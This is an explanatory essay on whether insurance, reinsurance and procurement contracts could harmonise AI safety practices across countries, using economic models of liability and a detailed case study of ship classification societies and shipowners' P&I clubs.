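# Can insurance and contracts alone harmonise AI safety practices across countries?

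## How insurance and contracts could carry a safety standard abroad

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety practices are the precautions a company takes to keep its AI systems from causing harm, such as testing a model before release, limiting what it can do unsupervised, guarding it against theft or reporting failures. A government can require these precautions by statute, but its statutes reach foreign companies only imperfectly, and a treaty needs many governments to agree. Private firms can require the same precautions of companies in other countries. An insurer can refuse to cover a company that skips the tests, and a large customer can refuse to buy from it.

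Using insurance and contracts to set safety standards is an example of what lawyers call private ordering, in which private parties make rules and enforce them through contracts, membership and refusal to deal, without legislation. Private ordering would harmonise safety practices if firms in different countries came to meet the same safety requirement and somebody checked them in a comparable way. The checking matters as much as the requirement. If a developer in Seoul hires an outside laboratory to test its model while a developer in Toronto fills in a questionnaire about its own tests, sharing a written requirement has done little to harmonise their practices.

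*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for a machine-readable safety certificate, treats insurance as a stronger influence on AI companies than regulation alone, because insurers could deny cover to any uncertified system and leave it "uninsurable, and therefore commercially unusable". The same passage calls such a system illegal, which assumes there is a law against it. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, think procurement standards may harmonise AI practice across borders, but they do not claim that market forces alone would protect society.

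### What the law still does

"Market forces alone" means there is no AI safety statute or treaty. Ordinary contract, liability and insurance law still apply, and private arrangements depend on them. A buyer whose supplier skipped the promised tests needs a court, or an arbitrator whose award a court will enforce, to get its money back. An insurer that cancels a policy because the applicant lied needs the same.

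Liability law, which makes people pay for harm they cause to others, gives companies a reason to buy liability insurance in the first place. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on a state report about advanced AI models, argued that insurance probably will not work without it. A company that does not expect to pay for the harm its systems do has nothing to insure. Even a law requiring it to buy insurance would not solve the problem, since premiums would no longer reflect that harm. Weil and Arnold also identified a gap that no contract can close, which is that a developer and its customer can agree on which of them bears a loss, but a stranger injured by the system is not a party to their agreement.

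### From a reinsurer to a supplier

Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, often from a few firms that operate worldwide. Suppose one reinsurer has contracts with insurers in Japan, Germany and Brazil, and at the next renewal it adds a condition to each contract that it will share losses only from AI systems that an outside body has tested. The three insurers could bear the whole risk of untested systems themselves, but their capital limits how much they can take on, so they put the same condition into the policies they sell.

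A Brazilian hospital group that wants liability cover must now produce a test report for its diagnostic software. The group is a deployer, a business that uses an AI model in its own operations, and it did not build the software. It therefore adds a term to its purchase contract requiring the vendor to supply a report and to demand one from the company whose model the product uses. This is a flow-down clause, which obliges a supplier to impose the same requirement on its own suppliers. A developer in California or Hangzhou then commissions a test because of a reinsurer's decision, without any legislature having required it.

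Any step in this chain can fail. The insurers may find another reinsurer that does not require the standard. The hospital group may go without cover or, if it is big enough, set up a captive, an insurance company that it owns. The vendor may be much larger than its customers and sign only its own standard terms. Moreira Tomei and colleagues point to Walmart and Apple as buyers whose purchasing rules shape labour conditions and environmental practice at suppliers around the world, but a hospital group has far less buying power. And if the vendor built on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, there may be no supplier to sign the clause.

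### What an insurer sells

An insurer sets the price of a policy, the premium, by adding its costs and a margin to the expected loss, which is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. A policy limit caps what the insurer will pay, and an exclusion removes a type of loss from the policy. When a policy neither includes nor excludes a risk by name, insurers call this silent cover. An insurer can use a safety standard to set prices, by charging less to firms that comply, or to decide whom to cover, by refusing firms that do not.

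Insurance can also make people less careful, because somebody else will bear the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) uses a formal model of accidents to show that the severity of this problem depends on what the insurer can observe. If an insurer can easily confirm that a factory has installed a safety device, it can tie the premium to the device and the policyholder will install it. But an insurer may see too little of how well an electric utility trains the operators of a nuclear plant, and cover would then weaken the utility's incentive to train them. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) finds that compulsory insurance likewise tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and reduce care when they cannot. AI safety involves both kinds of precaution. An inspector can confirm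 that a company has run a given test, but will struggle to judge how seriously its engineers took the result.

Adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest customers to be the most eager to buy insurance, also arises because insurers can't fully tell which customers are risky. If an insurer charges every firm the average price, careful firms find the policy too expensive and leave. The remaining firms are riskier than average, so the insurer has to raise the price, and more careful firms leave. Insurers use application forms, inspections and audits partly to prevent this, so they have a commercial reason to check on safety.

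Pooling risk works when policyholders' losses are independent. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each facing a 1% yearly chance of a $10m claim, expects ten claims and $100m in payouts a year, and will very rarely see more than twenty claims. If all 1,000 customers instead use the same AI model, and claims arise only when that model fails, the yearly average is still $100m, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10bn in a bad one. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) says such correlated losses will probably make insurers wary of large AI policies, since so many businesses depend on the models of a few companies. An insurer that excludes these losses from its policies protects itself, but gives up its say over how its customers guard against them.

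### One firm, one safeguard

A hypothetical firm has $1bn in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $10bn of harm. A safeguard costing $20m a year would halve that chance. The example assumes that courts would hold the firm liable for the whole harm, that premiums equal expected losses, and that the firm cares only about its average outcome.

| Situation | Expected yearly cost without the safeguard | Expected yearly cost with it | Saving to set against $20m |
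|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | $100m | $50m | $50m |
| Firm without insurance | $10m | $5m | $5m |
| Full cover, premium follows the risk | $100m | $50m | $50m |
| Full cover, insurer cannot see the safeguard | $100m | $100m | $0 |
| Policy limit of $50m (premium only) | $0.5m | $0.25m | $0.25m |
| Full cover where courts would award only $1bn | $10m | $5m | $5m |

The safeguard is worth having because it costs $20m and prevents $50m of expected harm. The uninsured firm still declines it. The firm cannot lose more than its $1bn in assets, even in a $10bn disaster, so the safeguard reduces its expected loss by only $5m. Such a firm is judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause and so too little reason to prevent it. In Shavell's model, a negligence rule, under which a firm that took proper care owes nothing, gives a stronger incentive than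 strict liability, under which it pays regardless. Even a negligence rule would not be enough here, because if the safeguard counted as proper care, adopting it would remove the firm's whole expected loss of $10m, which is only half of what the safeguard costs.

If the firm is fully insured and the insurer prices the risk accurately, the safeguard cuts the premium from $100m to $50m, which saves more than twice what the safeguard costs. If the insurer cannot tell whether the firm has the safeguard, insurance makes matters worse, because the firm loses even the $5m incentive it had before.

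But the firm would not buy this cover voluntarily. Cover and safeguard together cost $70m, while its expected loss with neither is $10m. Nine-tenths of the premium would go towards compensation that the firm could not have paid itself. Similarly, in Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. A risk-averse buyer may still want the policy, but in Shavell's model only if their assets exceed a critical level.

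Actual policies have limits, which greatly weaken the incentive. With a $50m limit, the safeguard saves the firm $250,000 in premium. Adding the $5m saving on its own assets brings the total to only about a quarter of the safeguard's cost. A policy of that size could be adequate for everyday claims but have almost no bearing on the disaster.

The last row matters most for harmonisation. If the firm moves to a country whose courts would award $1bn for the same event, the premium saving drops to $5m, even though the technology is unchanged and the insurer may use the same formula. The safeguard pays for itself only where expected awards exceed $4bn. Premiums can therefore pass on differences in national law instead of removing them. Those differences are large, according to Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), which lists uncertainty over which courts have jurisdiction, whose law applies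 and how much victims receive as complications for private insurance across borders. One of Tran's examples is a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model. If the chatbot gives false health information, the local company's liability is fairly clear but the American developer's is unsettled, so an insurer has little basis for pricing that part of the risk.

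An insurer could ignore price and require the safeguard everywhere as a condition of cover. In the country with $1bn awards, cover and the safeguard would together cost the firm $25m, against an expected loss of $10m if it went uninsured, so it would decline the policy unless it needed one for another reason. It might need one to borrow, since banks often lend only to borrowers who carry insurance. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) recounts how large construction projects stalled after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because insurers had cut back terrorism cover. An insurer's refusal can thus have great force when lenders require cover, though that episode ended with the American government stepping in to support the market.

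### Do insurers make the world safer?

Scholars have argued for decades over "regulation by insurance", the idea that insurers can act as private safety regulators. The best-known case for it is *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), in which the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers often know more about risk than government agencies do and have better reasons to assess it accurately. Their shorter version for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, adds that an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, whereas an agency that does so pays none of the damages.

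The examples of insurers improving safety are mostly domestic and American. Car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new models, and they were rating vehicles long before the federal regulator published its rollover ratings. Fire insurers developed many of the standards that builders and lawmakers later accepted. Liability insurers send engineers to landfills and turn the vague legal duty of "due care" into a list of specific steps. On this view, a premium works like a tax on risk, and each policyholder decides which precautions are worth their cost.

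That last feature, which Ben-Shahar and Logue count as a strength, makes harmonisation harder. A regulator sets one rule for everybody, but an insurer who works through prices lets firms with different costs choose different levels of safety. To create a common standard, insurers would all have to insist on the same particular measures. Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument also relies on the law, since it assumes that courts apply simple liability rules in the background, and they concede that insurers' incentives will sometimes diverge from society's.

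The most prominent sceptics are two other law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who published their critique in 2022. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, summarises the sceptics' objection that much of what passes for regulation partly corrects a problem insurance itself created. On this view, cover makes policyholders careless, and the insurer's inspections restore some of the lost care. Abraham and Schwarcz argue that a deductible, the first slice of a loss that the policyholder pays, is better understood as an absence of insurance than as a safety tool. They also doubt that competing insurers will invest much in prevention, because an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival that can charge less, having avoided the expense. Trout reports both arguments and accepts the one about competition.

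Liability insurers also have an incentive to reduce legal claims rather than harm, because claims are what they pay for. Hiring good lawyers may reduce claims for less money than hiring good engineers. In *The Dark Side of Insurance*, Avraham and Porat (2023) argue that insurers as a group profit from the persistence of risk, since a safe world would need fewer policies. Abraham and Schwarcz are also sceptical of insurers, but they do not accept that argument.

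The evidence on whether insurance makes people safer is mixed. Trout cites research that found strong signs of moral hazard in car insurance, but also an American study in which drivers who let insurers monitor them became 30% safer. In studies of pollution insurance, cover for small and frequent releases did little good and sometimes did harm, while cover for rare disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced them. Workers' compensation is often cited as a success. Trout reports that after American states made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Factories changed over those two decades, so insurers were not responsible for the whole decline. The states had also rewritten the liability rules first, and they require employers to carry the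 insurance.

### Trout's test

Cristian Trout has tried to turn these examples into a two-step test. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, so he has a professional interest in the answer. He says he did the research before joining and that the company did not fund it.

The first step in the test is to identify what distorts a firm's incentives when it has no insurance. If markets and courts already induce the right amount of care, insurance can only reduce it. Insurance can improve matters only by correcting distortions, and Trout finds several among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They race for market share, and a large enough catastrophe would leave them unable to pay the damages they owed. Each pays in full for its safety research while competitors share the benefit, and an accident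 at one would damage the reputation of all. He expects insurers to add most where the victims are strangers and least where they are customers, who can take their business elsewhere. Contracts are more useful to customers, because they protect the people who sign them.

The other step is to check whether conditions let insurers realise that potential. Trout looks at the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the structure of the insurance market. Insurers make more effort with a few large corporate clients than with many small ones, and people in the industry told him that policies above roughly $100m get disproportionate attention. Specialist insurers do better than generalists. Clear and strict liability helps because it leaves less to dispute. Insurers do worse when technology changes quickly, when misuse is deliberate, or when claims surface decades after the act.

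The disagreement about AI is over this last set of conditions. Schwarcz and Wolff stress that companies do not have to report many AI incidents, so insurers lack loss data, and that experts have reached little consensus on which safeguards work. Without that consensus, insurers are unlikely to require the same safeguards in every country. Trout replies that insurers can learn by deliberately attacking an AI system to see how it fails, which is far cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear reactor. He adds that even crude premiums, based on a company's size and how widely it deploys its models, would discourage reckless growth. They may do so, but premiums that ignore safeguards give companies no reason to adopt them, as the worked example shows.

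Still, Trout does not think the market will achieve this on its own. He concludes that governments would have to require frontier developers to insure against catastrophe, preferably through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. His test also starts from local liability rules, so it could give different answers in countries with different rules.

### Four questions for any scheme

The weak points in the chain suggest what to ask of any private safety standard, whether it governs ships, garment factories or AI models.

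1. Who can refuse business to a firm that ignores the standard? A refusal has force only if the firm needs what the other party sells and cannot get it elsewhere on easier terms.
2. Who checks compliance, and who pays the checker? The work usually falls to a verifier, an outside body such as an auditor, a surveyor or a rating agency. A verifier who depends on fees from the firms it inspects may lose a client each time it fails one.
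3. Which firms escape? Some go uninsured, insure themselves or find a lenient competitor. If the most dangerous firms are the ones that leave, high compliance among the rest says little about safety.
4. What does the law contribute? Every scheme uses courts. Some also depend on compulsory insurance, licensing or inspection by the state, and their success is then no evidence for market forces alone.

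## Ship classification societies

In the eighteenth century, London insurers often had to price insurance for ships they had never seen. In 1760 a group of underwriters, who take on insurance risks, formed a society at Lloyd's coffee house to keep a register of ships. Its surveyors graded each hull with a vowel, A being the best, and later added a number for the anchors, ropes and other equipment, hence the expression "A1". Underwriters used the grades to decide which ships to cover. Shipowners who thought the grading unfair started a rival register in 1799, and the two merged in 1834 to form what is now Lloyd's Register, which is separate from the Lloyd's insurance market.

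Lloyd's Register was the first classification society, a private organisation that writes technical rules for ships, inspects ships against them and certifies those that comply as "in class". Insurers, charterers (firms that hire ships), cargo owners and governments all found the certificates useful, and according to Smeele and Stevens in *Classification societies and the public interest*, nobody can now operate a vessel commercially without one. The early societies surveyed ships at the request of insurers, but today the shipowner picks the society and pays it. Many of the system's problems come from that change.

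### How a ship gains and loses class

Suppose a Greek company orders a bulk carrier from a South Korean yard and registers it in Liberia. Liberia becomes the ship's flag state, the country responsible for seeing that it is safe. The yard sends its drawings to a classification society, which checks the hull, machinery and electrical systems against its rules. Surveyors visit during construction, and if the finished ship passes, the society issues a class certificate. The yard or the owner pays for this work, and the owner pays for later surveys.

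Those surveys typically run on a five-year cycle. *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2012), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, describes the cycle that the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) uses. A surveyor visits every year and does a fuller check halfway through the cycle. Every fifth year, surveyors carry out a "special survey", in which they go inside the tanks to look for corrosion and fatigue, and measure the thickness of the steel with ultrasound. They tell the owner what to repair, and ABS renews the certificate once they are satisfied. ABS can also suspend or cancel a ship's class.

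Suppose that in the ship's fifteenth year a surveyor finds badly corroded frames and the owner, short of cash, puts off the repair. The society suspends class. Insurers typically cover only ships in class, as the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* notes. The liability clubs, through which shipowners insure one another, also ask for class, and a charterer will often want confirmation of it before hiring the ship. The bank that financed the ship has usually made class and insurance conditions of the loan, so it can demand its money back. Liberia can withdraw the safety certificates that treaties require, and port officials may then stop the ship from sailing.

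Few private refusals are stronger than a classification society's refusal to certify a ship, because the owner needs something from nearly all the parties that ask for the certificate. An owner who is refused can pay for the steel repairs, scrap the ship or look for another society.

### Common rules, and the treaty behind them

The leading societies coordinate through the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), formed in 1968. Its members agree on minimum technical standards and write them into their own rules. IACS's *Classification Societies in a Nutshell* says that members' rules cover more than 90% of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage. To join, a society must meet membership criteria and comply with an independently audited quality scheme. A ship can therefore have its special survey in China and its next annual survey in the Gulf, with surveyors in both places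 applying the same rules. Few private standards come closer to harmonisation, since the members share a way of checking as well as requirements.

The 90% is a share of tonnage, though, so one large container ship counts as much as dozens of small coasters. The Russian Maritime Register of Shipping's *Information (instruction) for shipowners following the IACS Council decision* (2022) counted about 150 classification societies worldwide, most of them outside the association. Smeele and Stevens describe some of these non-members as less reputable.

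Insurance does not fully explain the 90% either. De Bruyne's *Tort Law and the Regulation of Classification Societies* distinguishes between societies' private and public roles. In the private role, a society certifies for the owner that a ship meets the society's own rules. In the public role, it certifies on behalf of the flag state that the ship complies with international treaties. The most important of these is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which requires flag states to ensure that their ships meet minimum standards of construction, equipment and operation. Many flag states lack the resources or the desire to inspect ships themselves, so they delegate the work to societies, which they call "recognised organisations".

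Insurers were asking for ships to be classed long before governments agreed the first version of SOLAS in 1914. But De Bruyne explains that the treaty standards now require owners to apply to a recognised organisation for classification. Even an owner who did not care about insurance would need to have a ship classed. The societies supply most of the technical content of the rules, but much of the compulsion comes from the treaty, and no one can say how much of the 90% would remain without the treaty.

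### Class hopping

An owner facing an expensive repair may move the ship to a more lenient society, a practice called class hopping. Societies depend on owners' fees, much as credit rating agencies depend on fees from the companies they rate. After the tanker Erika sank in 1999, critics complained that hopping was too easy. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Others sink in Erika’s wake* reported that four societies had classed the ship at various times.

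Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, used six years of port inspection records covering 7,500 vessels to test whether ships in poor condition are more likely to change flag or classification society. Their bivariate probit model estimates the chances of the two changes together and allows for hidden factors that affect both. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to switch, and so were ships that had switched before. One motive for switching is that port authorities use a ship's flag and society to decide which vessels to inspect, so a switch may lower the odds of an inspection.

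The finding fits the idea that owners seek out lenient societies, but it has other possible explanations. Old, worn ships probably change hands more often, and a new owner may prefer a society it already knows. A strict society may also have expelled the ship, in which case the switch resulted from the society enforcing its rules.

The association's main remedy is a set of rules on transfer of class. When a ship moves from one member to another, the old society must hand over its record of overdue surveys and outstanding repairs, and the new one may not issue a full certificate until the owner has dealt with them. Owners should therefore no longer be able to escape a repair order by switching to another member. After the Erika sank, the European Union put similar requirements into law for the societies it recognises, and it can fine them or withdraw their recognition.

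Transfer rules bind only the association's members, so an owner can still move to a society outside it. They also pass on only what the old society found, so they don't help with corrosion that no surveyor has noticed. Poor inspection contributed at least as much as hopping to the two best-known tanker disasters of the period, and one of the ships never changed society.

### The Erika and the Prestige

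The Erika, a Maltese-flagged tanker built in 1975, broke up in bad weather off Brittany in December 1999 while carrying 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The Italian society RINA had certified the ship for both its owner and Malta, according to ITIC's *ERIKA* (2024), a case summary from an insurer of maritime professionals. Experts appointed by the French courts concluded that serious corrosion had caused the ballast tanks to collapse, and thought RINA should have been able to detect the corrosion in its 1999 surveys.

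The oil company Total, a very large customer that had chartered the ship, also missed the problem. Total could have refused the ship, and it had its own inspection procedure, known as vetting, for deciding whether to accept a tanker. According to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, the French courts found that proper vetting would have revealed that the Erika was unfit for Atlantic storms and that there was a problem with the renewal of its class certificate.

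The Prestige began to break up off north-western Spain in November 2002 and, by De Bruyne's account, spilled some 64,000 tonnes of oil. ABS had classed the ship since its launch in 1976, so class hopping played no part. The appeals court's account of the years before the sinking suggests how hard it is for one society to tighten the rules.

In February 2000, two months after the Erika sank, ABS proposed several changes to the leading societies' rules. One would have required special surveys to include a computer analysis predicting where a ship's structure would corrode or weaken. ABS said the changes were needed immediately, but the other societies did not agree to them on that timetable, and ABS did not adopt any of them alone. ABS also said it was reviewing the survey records of the 900 ships in its class that were more than 20 years old, but it never carried out a meaningful review.

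ABS surveyors examined the Prestige in Guangzhou in April and May 2001, and ABS renewed its class for another five years. In October 2001, after a structural failure on the Castor, another tanker it classed, ABS concluded that surveyors should carefully inspect the ballast tanks of certain older tankers every year. ABS had not yet put that change into effect when a surveyor in the United Arab Emirates passed the Prestige in May 2002, and the ship's hull failed six months later.

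The court did not say why ABS waited for the others. Competition is a plausible reason, since owners of old tankers could have moved to a society that did not demand the extra analysis. Common minimum rules should stop members from undercutting one another in this way, but only once the members agree to raise the minimum. Governments took the blunter step of phasing out the single-hulled design that both ships shared, first in the United States and later through the European Union and the International Maritime Organization (the United Nations agency for shipping).

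### Whether a careless society has to pay

De Bruyne argues that the risk of liability could make classification societies more careful, because they are professional firms that weigh what a careless certificate might cost them. The risk of liability varies widely from one court to another.

French courts held the classification society RINA and the oil company Total criminally responsible for the pollution from the tanker Erika, along with the representative of the ship's owner and the head of the ship's management company. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such cases, upheld this in 2012. The IOPC Funds (2019), the international bodies that compensate victims of tanker spills, report that the damages awarded were €203.8m, including €4.3m for purely ecological harm. According to ITIC, RINA paid the claimants €35.8m, and the overall damage was around €500m.

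Spain sued ABS in New York in 2003 over the Prestige and lost. American courts give societies considerable protection. Spain conceded that they should be exempt from claims of ordinary negligence but argued that ABS had been reckless. The trial court held that ABS owed Spain no duty even to avoid recklessness. The Second Circuit left that question open and ruled in 2012 that there was too little evidence of recklessness for a trial. English law has also favoured the societies. According to Mondaq, the House of Lords decided in 1995 that the Japanese society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai owed no duty of care to the owners of cargo aboard the Nicholas H, a ship its surveyor had inspected.

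Societies have also tried to claim the legal immunity of the states they work for. ABS did so when France sued it over the Prestige, but the Cour de cassation (2019) dismissed ABS's appeal. RINA made the same argument after the Al-Salam Boccaccio 98, which it had certified for Panama, sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. In 2020 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that survivors and bereaved families could sue in Italy (Agence Europe, *Italian companies which certified a sinking Panamanian vessel*). De Bruyne thinks the societies' double role weakens the deterrent effect of liability. Claiming immunity may be one way it does so, although both of these claims failed.

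Surveyors everywhere may apply the same rules, but liability for applying them badly depends on where the victims can sue, and the shared rules have done little to change that.

### Inspectors whom the owner does not pay

Governments have another check on both ships and societies. Under port state control, officials may board a foreign ship in port and detain it if it is unsafe. The state pays these inspectors, and the shipowner can choose different inspectors only by avoiding the port.

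The maritime authorities of Canada and most of coastal Europe coordinate their ship inspections under an agreement called the Paris MoU. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 16,474 inspections in 2025, of which 60% found deficiencies and 688 (4.18%) led to detention. Most detentions do not count against a classification society, because problems such as a jammed fire door or an unpaid crew can arise long after its surveyor has left. The authorities separately record detentions for deficiencies within a society's responsibility, and adding up the figures for each society gives about 100 for the year.

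The authorities also rate the societies over three years. The eight societies with the most inspections all belong to the classification association, as do a few of the smaller ones.

| Society | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions tied to the society's work | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight largest, combined | 67,989 | 161 | 0.24% |
| ABS (one of the eight) | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% |
| RINA (one of the eight) | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% |
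| Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (one of the eight) | 8,908 | 42 | 0.47% |
| All others except the Russian Register | 6,049 | 141 | 2.3% |
| Bulgarian Register (one of the others) | 273 | 11 | 4.0% |
| Unnamed "other" societies | 342 | 35 | 10.2% |
| Russian Register | 146 | 0 | 0% |

The smaller societies' rate is about ten times that of the big eight. Some of this gap must come from the ships themselves, since careful owners with new ships are more likely to choose a leading society, and the figures do not adjust for age or type. Even so, we would expect such a gap if the worst ships end up with the least demanding societies. In 2025 the authorities also saw a measurable decline in some societies' quality, though not yet enough to change their ratings.

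Published ratings put pressure on classification societies that does not come from their customers. An owner may want a lenient society, but a society with a poor record can attract more inspections to the owner's ship. Laursen's *Flag and Class* (2012) described an earlier Paris MoU list of societies' performance as an attempt to "name and shame" the poor performers. But Cariou and Wolff's findings suggest that using a ship's society to select it for inspection also gives the owner a reason to change society.

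There is some evidence that inspections improve ships. In *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff studied 4,080 Swedish observations from 1996 to 2001, including 874 repeat inspections. Ships had 63% fewer reported deficiencies at the next inspection. A ship that did unusually badly once would probably have done somewhat better the next time anyway, so the true effect may be smaller. Public officials with the power to detain ships carried out these inspections, so the result is not evidence that private classification works.

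### The Russian Register

Membership of the association was meant to show that a society was competent. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the association expelled the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping, a member since 1969, on grounds other than competence. The official statement, published in Maritime London's *IACS Council withdraws Russian Register’s membership of IACS* (2022), cites sanctions in the United Kingdom, where the association is based, and outside legal advice. At least 75% of the members had to agree. Lloyd's List adds that the European Union had targeted the Register as a state-owned entity. The Register told Interfax (2022) that the association's council still accepted that it was competent and that its removal would not make the ships in its class less safe.

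Lloyd's Register and the Norwegian society DNV also announced that they were ending or winding down their business with Russia, Insurance Journal (2022) reported. The Lieber Institute described societies and ship registries dropping Russian-controlled vessels, which made it steadily harder for those vessels to stay insured. It also expected that societies outside the association might pick up the business, since the sanctions did not bind them.

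The Register replied that its certificates remained valid. Its legal position was strong, because under the treaties the flag state decides which societies may certify its ships, and membership of a private association gives a society no special status. The Register said 68 flag states recognised it. Expulsion could make insurers and charterers lose confidence in it, but did not remove its authority to certify ships on behalf of flag states.

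The Register's record since then is good, but it is weak evidence because it rests on few inspections. The Paris MoU puts the Register in its top category for 2023 to 2025, with no detentions tied to its work in 146 inspections. A society with a true detention rate of 2%, far worse than the leading ones, would still have about a one in twenty chance of a clean record over that many inspections. The Register is also missing from the single-year table for 2025, which lists societies with at least ten inspections, so European and Canadian officials evidently inspected very few of its ships that year. Russia's membership of the Paris MoU has been suspended since May 2022. The Register may well still apply much the same technical rules as before, but Western insurers and port officials now have fewer ways to check.

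Political pressure had reached the societies' customers before 2022. Lloyd's List's *Subterfuge shipping investigation* found that societies had quietly dropped many of the tankers that carried Iranian and Venezuelan crude oil in breach of American sanctions. Sanctioned ships can often find another flag quickly. Lloyd's List's *Flag hopping hits unprecedented levels among sanctioned fleet* reported that 36% of the vessels sanctioned in 2025 had already changed flag, and that the average time to the first change had fallen from 85 days to 45.

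The Paris MoU warns of false flags, fraudulent certificates and possibly substandard ships that pass along European coasts without calling at a port, so its inspectors cannot reach them. If such a ship also has a buyer for its cargo and an insurer who will accept a lesser certificate, losing its classification from a leading society may do its owner little harm.

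## Shipowners' liability clubs and their reinsurance

Shipowners need class partly because their liability insurers ask for it, and most of those insurers are clubs that the shipowners own. Commercial insurers usually cover damage to the ship itself, while protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs cover what the owner owes to other people. At the UK P&I Club, these liabilities include deaths and injuries, lost cargo, oil pollution, collisions and the removal of wrecks. The clubs do not aim to make a profit. They are mutual insurers, the form that Trout prefers for frontier AI developers.

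The International Group of P&I Clubs says its twelve member clubs cover about 87% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. *Gulf War Risk Insurance Pulled as Reinsurers Exit* (Schuler, 2026) puts the share at about 90%. The clubs compete for members, but they share their largest claims and buy reinsurance together, so a badly run ship in one club can cost the other eleven money.

### One claim, twelve clubs

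Suppose a container ship that the Norwegian club Gard insures loses power and wrecks a gas terminal, and the claims come to $1.2bn. Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025) sets out who would pay.

| Layer in 2026/27 | Part of the claim | Who pays | Share of a $1.2bn claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club retention | First $10m | The ship's own club | $10m |
| Pool | $10m to $100m | All twelve clubs | $90m |
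| Reinsurance, layer 1 | $100m to $750m | Reinsurers, after a deductible | $650m |
| Reinsurance, layer 2 | $750m to $1.5bn | Reinsurers | $450m |
| Reinsurance, layer 3 | $1.5bn to $2.35bn | Reinsurers | $0 |
| Overspill cover | $2.35bn to $3.35bn | Reinsurers | $0 |

Gard pays the first $10m alone, and the pool pays the next $90m. Another club, West P&I, reports that its share of other clubs' pool claims was 7.63%, which was low because of its own good record (*Report and accounts 2026*, 2026). At that rate the accident would cost West about $6.9m, although none of its ships was near the terminal.

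The clubs also bear the deductible in layer 1 through Hydra, a captive insurer they jointly own in Bermuda. Hydra covers the first $103.6m of each year's losses in that layer. If this were the year's first big claim, the clubs would pay $203.6m between them and outside reinsurers would pay about $996m.

Shipowners then pay again through their premiums. In March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power and brought down a bridge in Baltimore. At the next renewal, the cost of the Group's reinsurance rose for every category of vessel, according to West P&I's *Group Reinsurance Rates 2025/26*. For 2026/27 Gard lists lower or unchanged rates for tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships, but a 15% rise for container ships, to about $1.02 per gross ton (a measure of a ship's volume). At that rate, the owner of a 100,000-ton container ship pays about $102,000 a year towards the joint reinsurance,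 about $13,000 more than before, regardless of how carefully the crew sails.

These sums matter to a club but much less to any one of its members. An owner who contributes 1% of West's income would bear roughly $69,000 of the pool's $90m, which gives the owner little reason to inspect a competitor's ships. Bennett (2000) argues in *Mutuality at a Distance* that shipowners spread around the world can't watch one another as neighbours in a village might, so the clubs employ professional managers to decide whom to admit, what to charge and how to prevent losses. Bennett found that the managers rely on trust and tacit knowledge of their members as well as on calculation.

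### How the clubs set standards

Nineteenth-century British shipowners also ran mutual clubs to insure hulls, but those clubs failed. Billah (2008), in *Incentive Effect of Liability Rules in the Presence of Liability Insurance*, recounts that they charged fixed premiums. After Britain opened marine insurance to more competition in 1824, commercial insurers offered better rates for well-built ships, leaving the clubs with the "rust buckets" until they dissolved. Modern clubs try to avoid this adverse selection by varying their premiums and choosing their members.

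Clubs and hull insurers also set conditions. Lean (2004), writing about the club Steamship Mutual, explains that club rules require members to keep to proper standards and exclude cover if they do not. Billah notes that many hull policies end automatically if the ship changes its classification society or loses its class, unless the insurers agree otherwise.

Clubs check ships themselves rather than relying entirely on the class certificate. Under the UK P&I Club's *Ship Inspection Programme*, experts examine members' ships in port. A club may also ask for a condition survey before it accepts an old ship, and can refuse cover until the owner repairs any defects. A club has a stronger reason than a classification society to inspect carefully, because it may have to pay for a spill caused by corrosion it overlooked.

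But a club can refuse only the bad operators it can identify. Coghlin argues in *Tightening the screw on substandard shipping* that identifying them is difficult, and that marine insurers should share more of what they know, with changes to competition law if necessary. Otherwise, an owner whom one club has identified as a bad operator may be able to join another club that knows less.

There is little evidence that the clubs' efforts prevent accidents. Bennett (2001), in *Mutual risk*, concluded that the clubs make a "modest contribution" to safety and environmental regulation. Billah is more optimistic but concedes that before-and-after comparisons are hard, because marine liability insurance is about as old as the liability itself. The best figures in Billah's article come from Gard, whose average claim for an injured crew member fell from about $25,000 to $15,000 between 1993 and 2003.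 The number of claims fell too, even as Gard insured more tonnage. Billah attributes part of the improvement to Gard's research into the causes of injuries.

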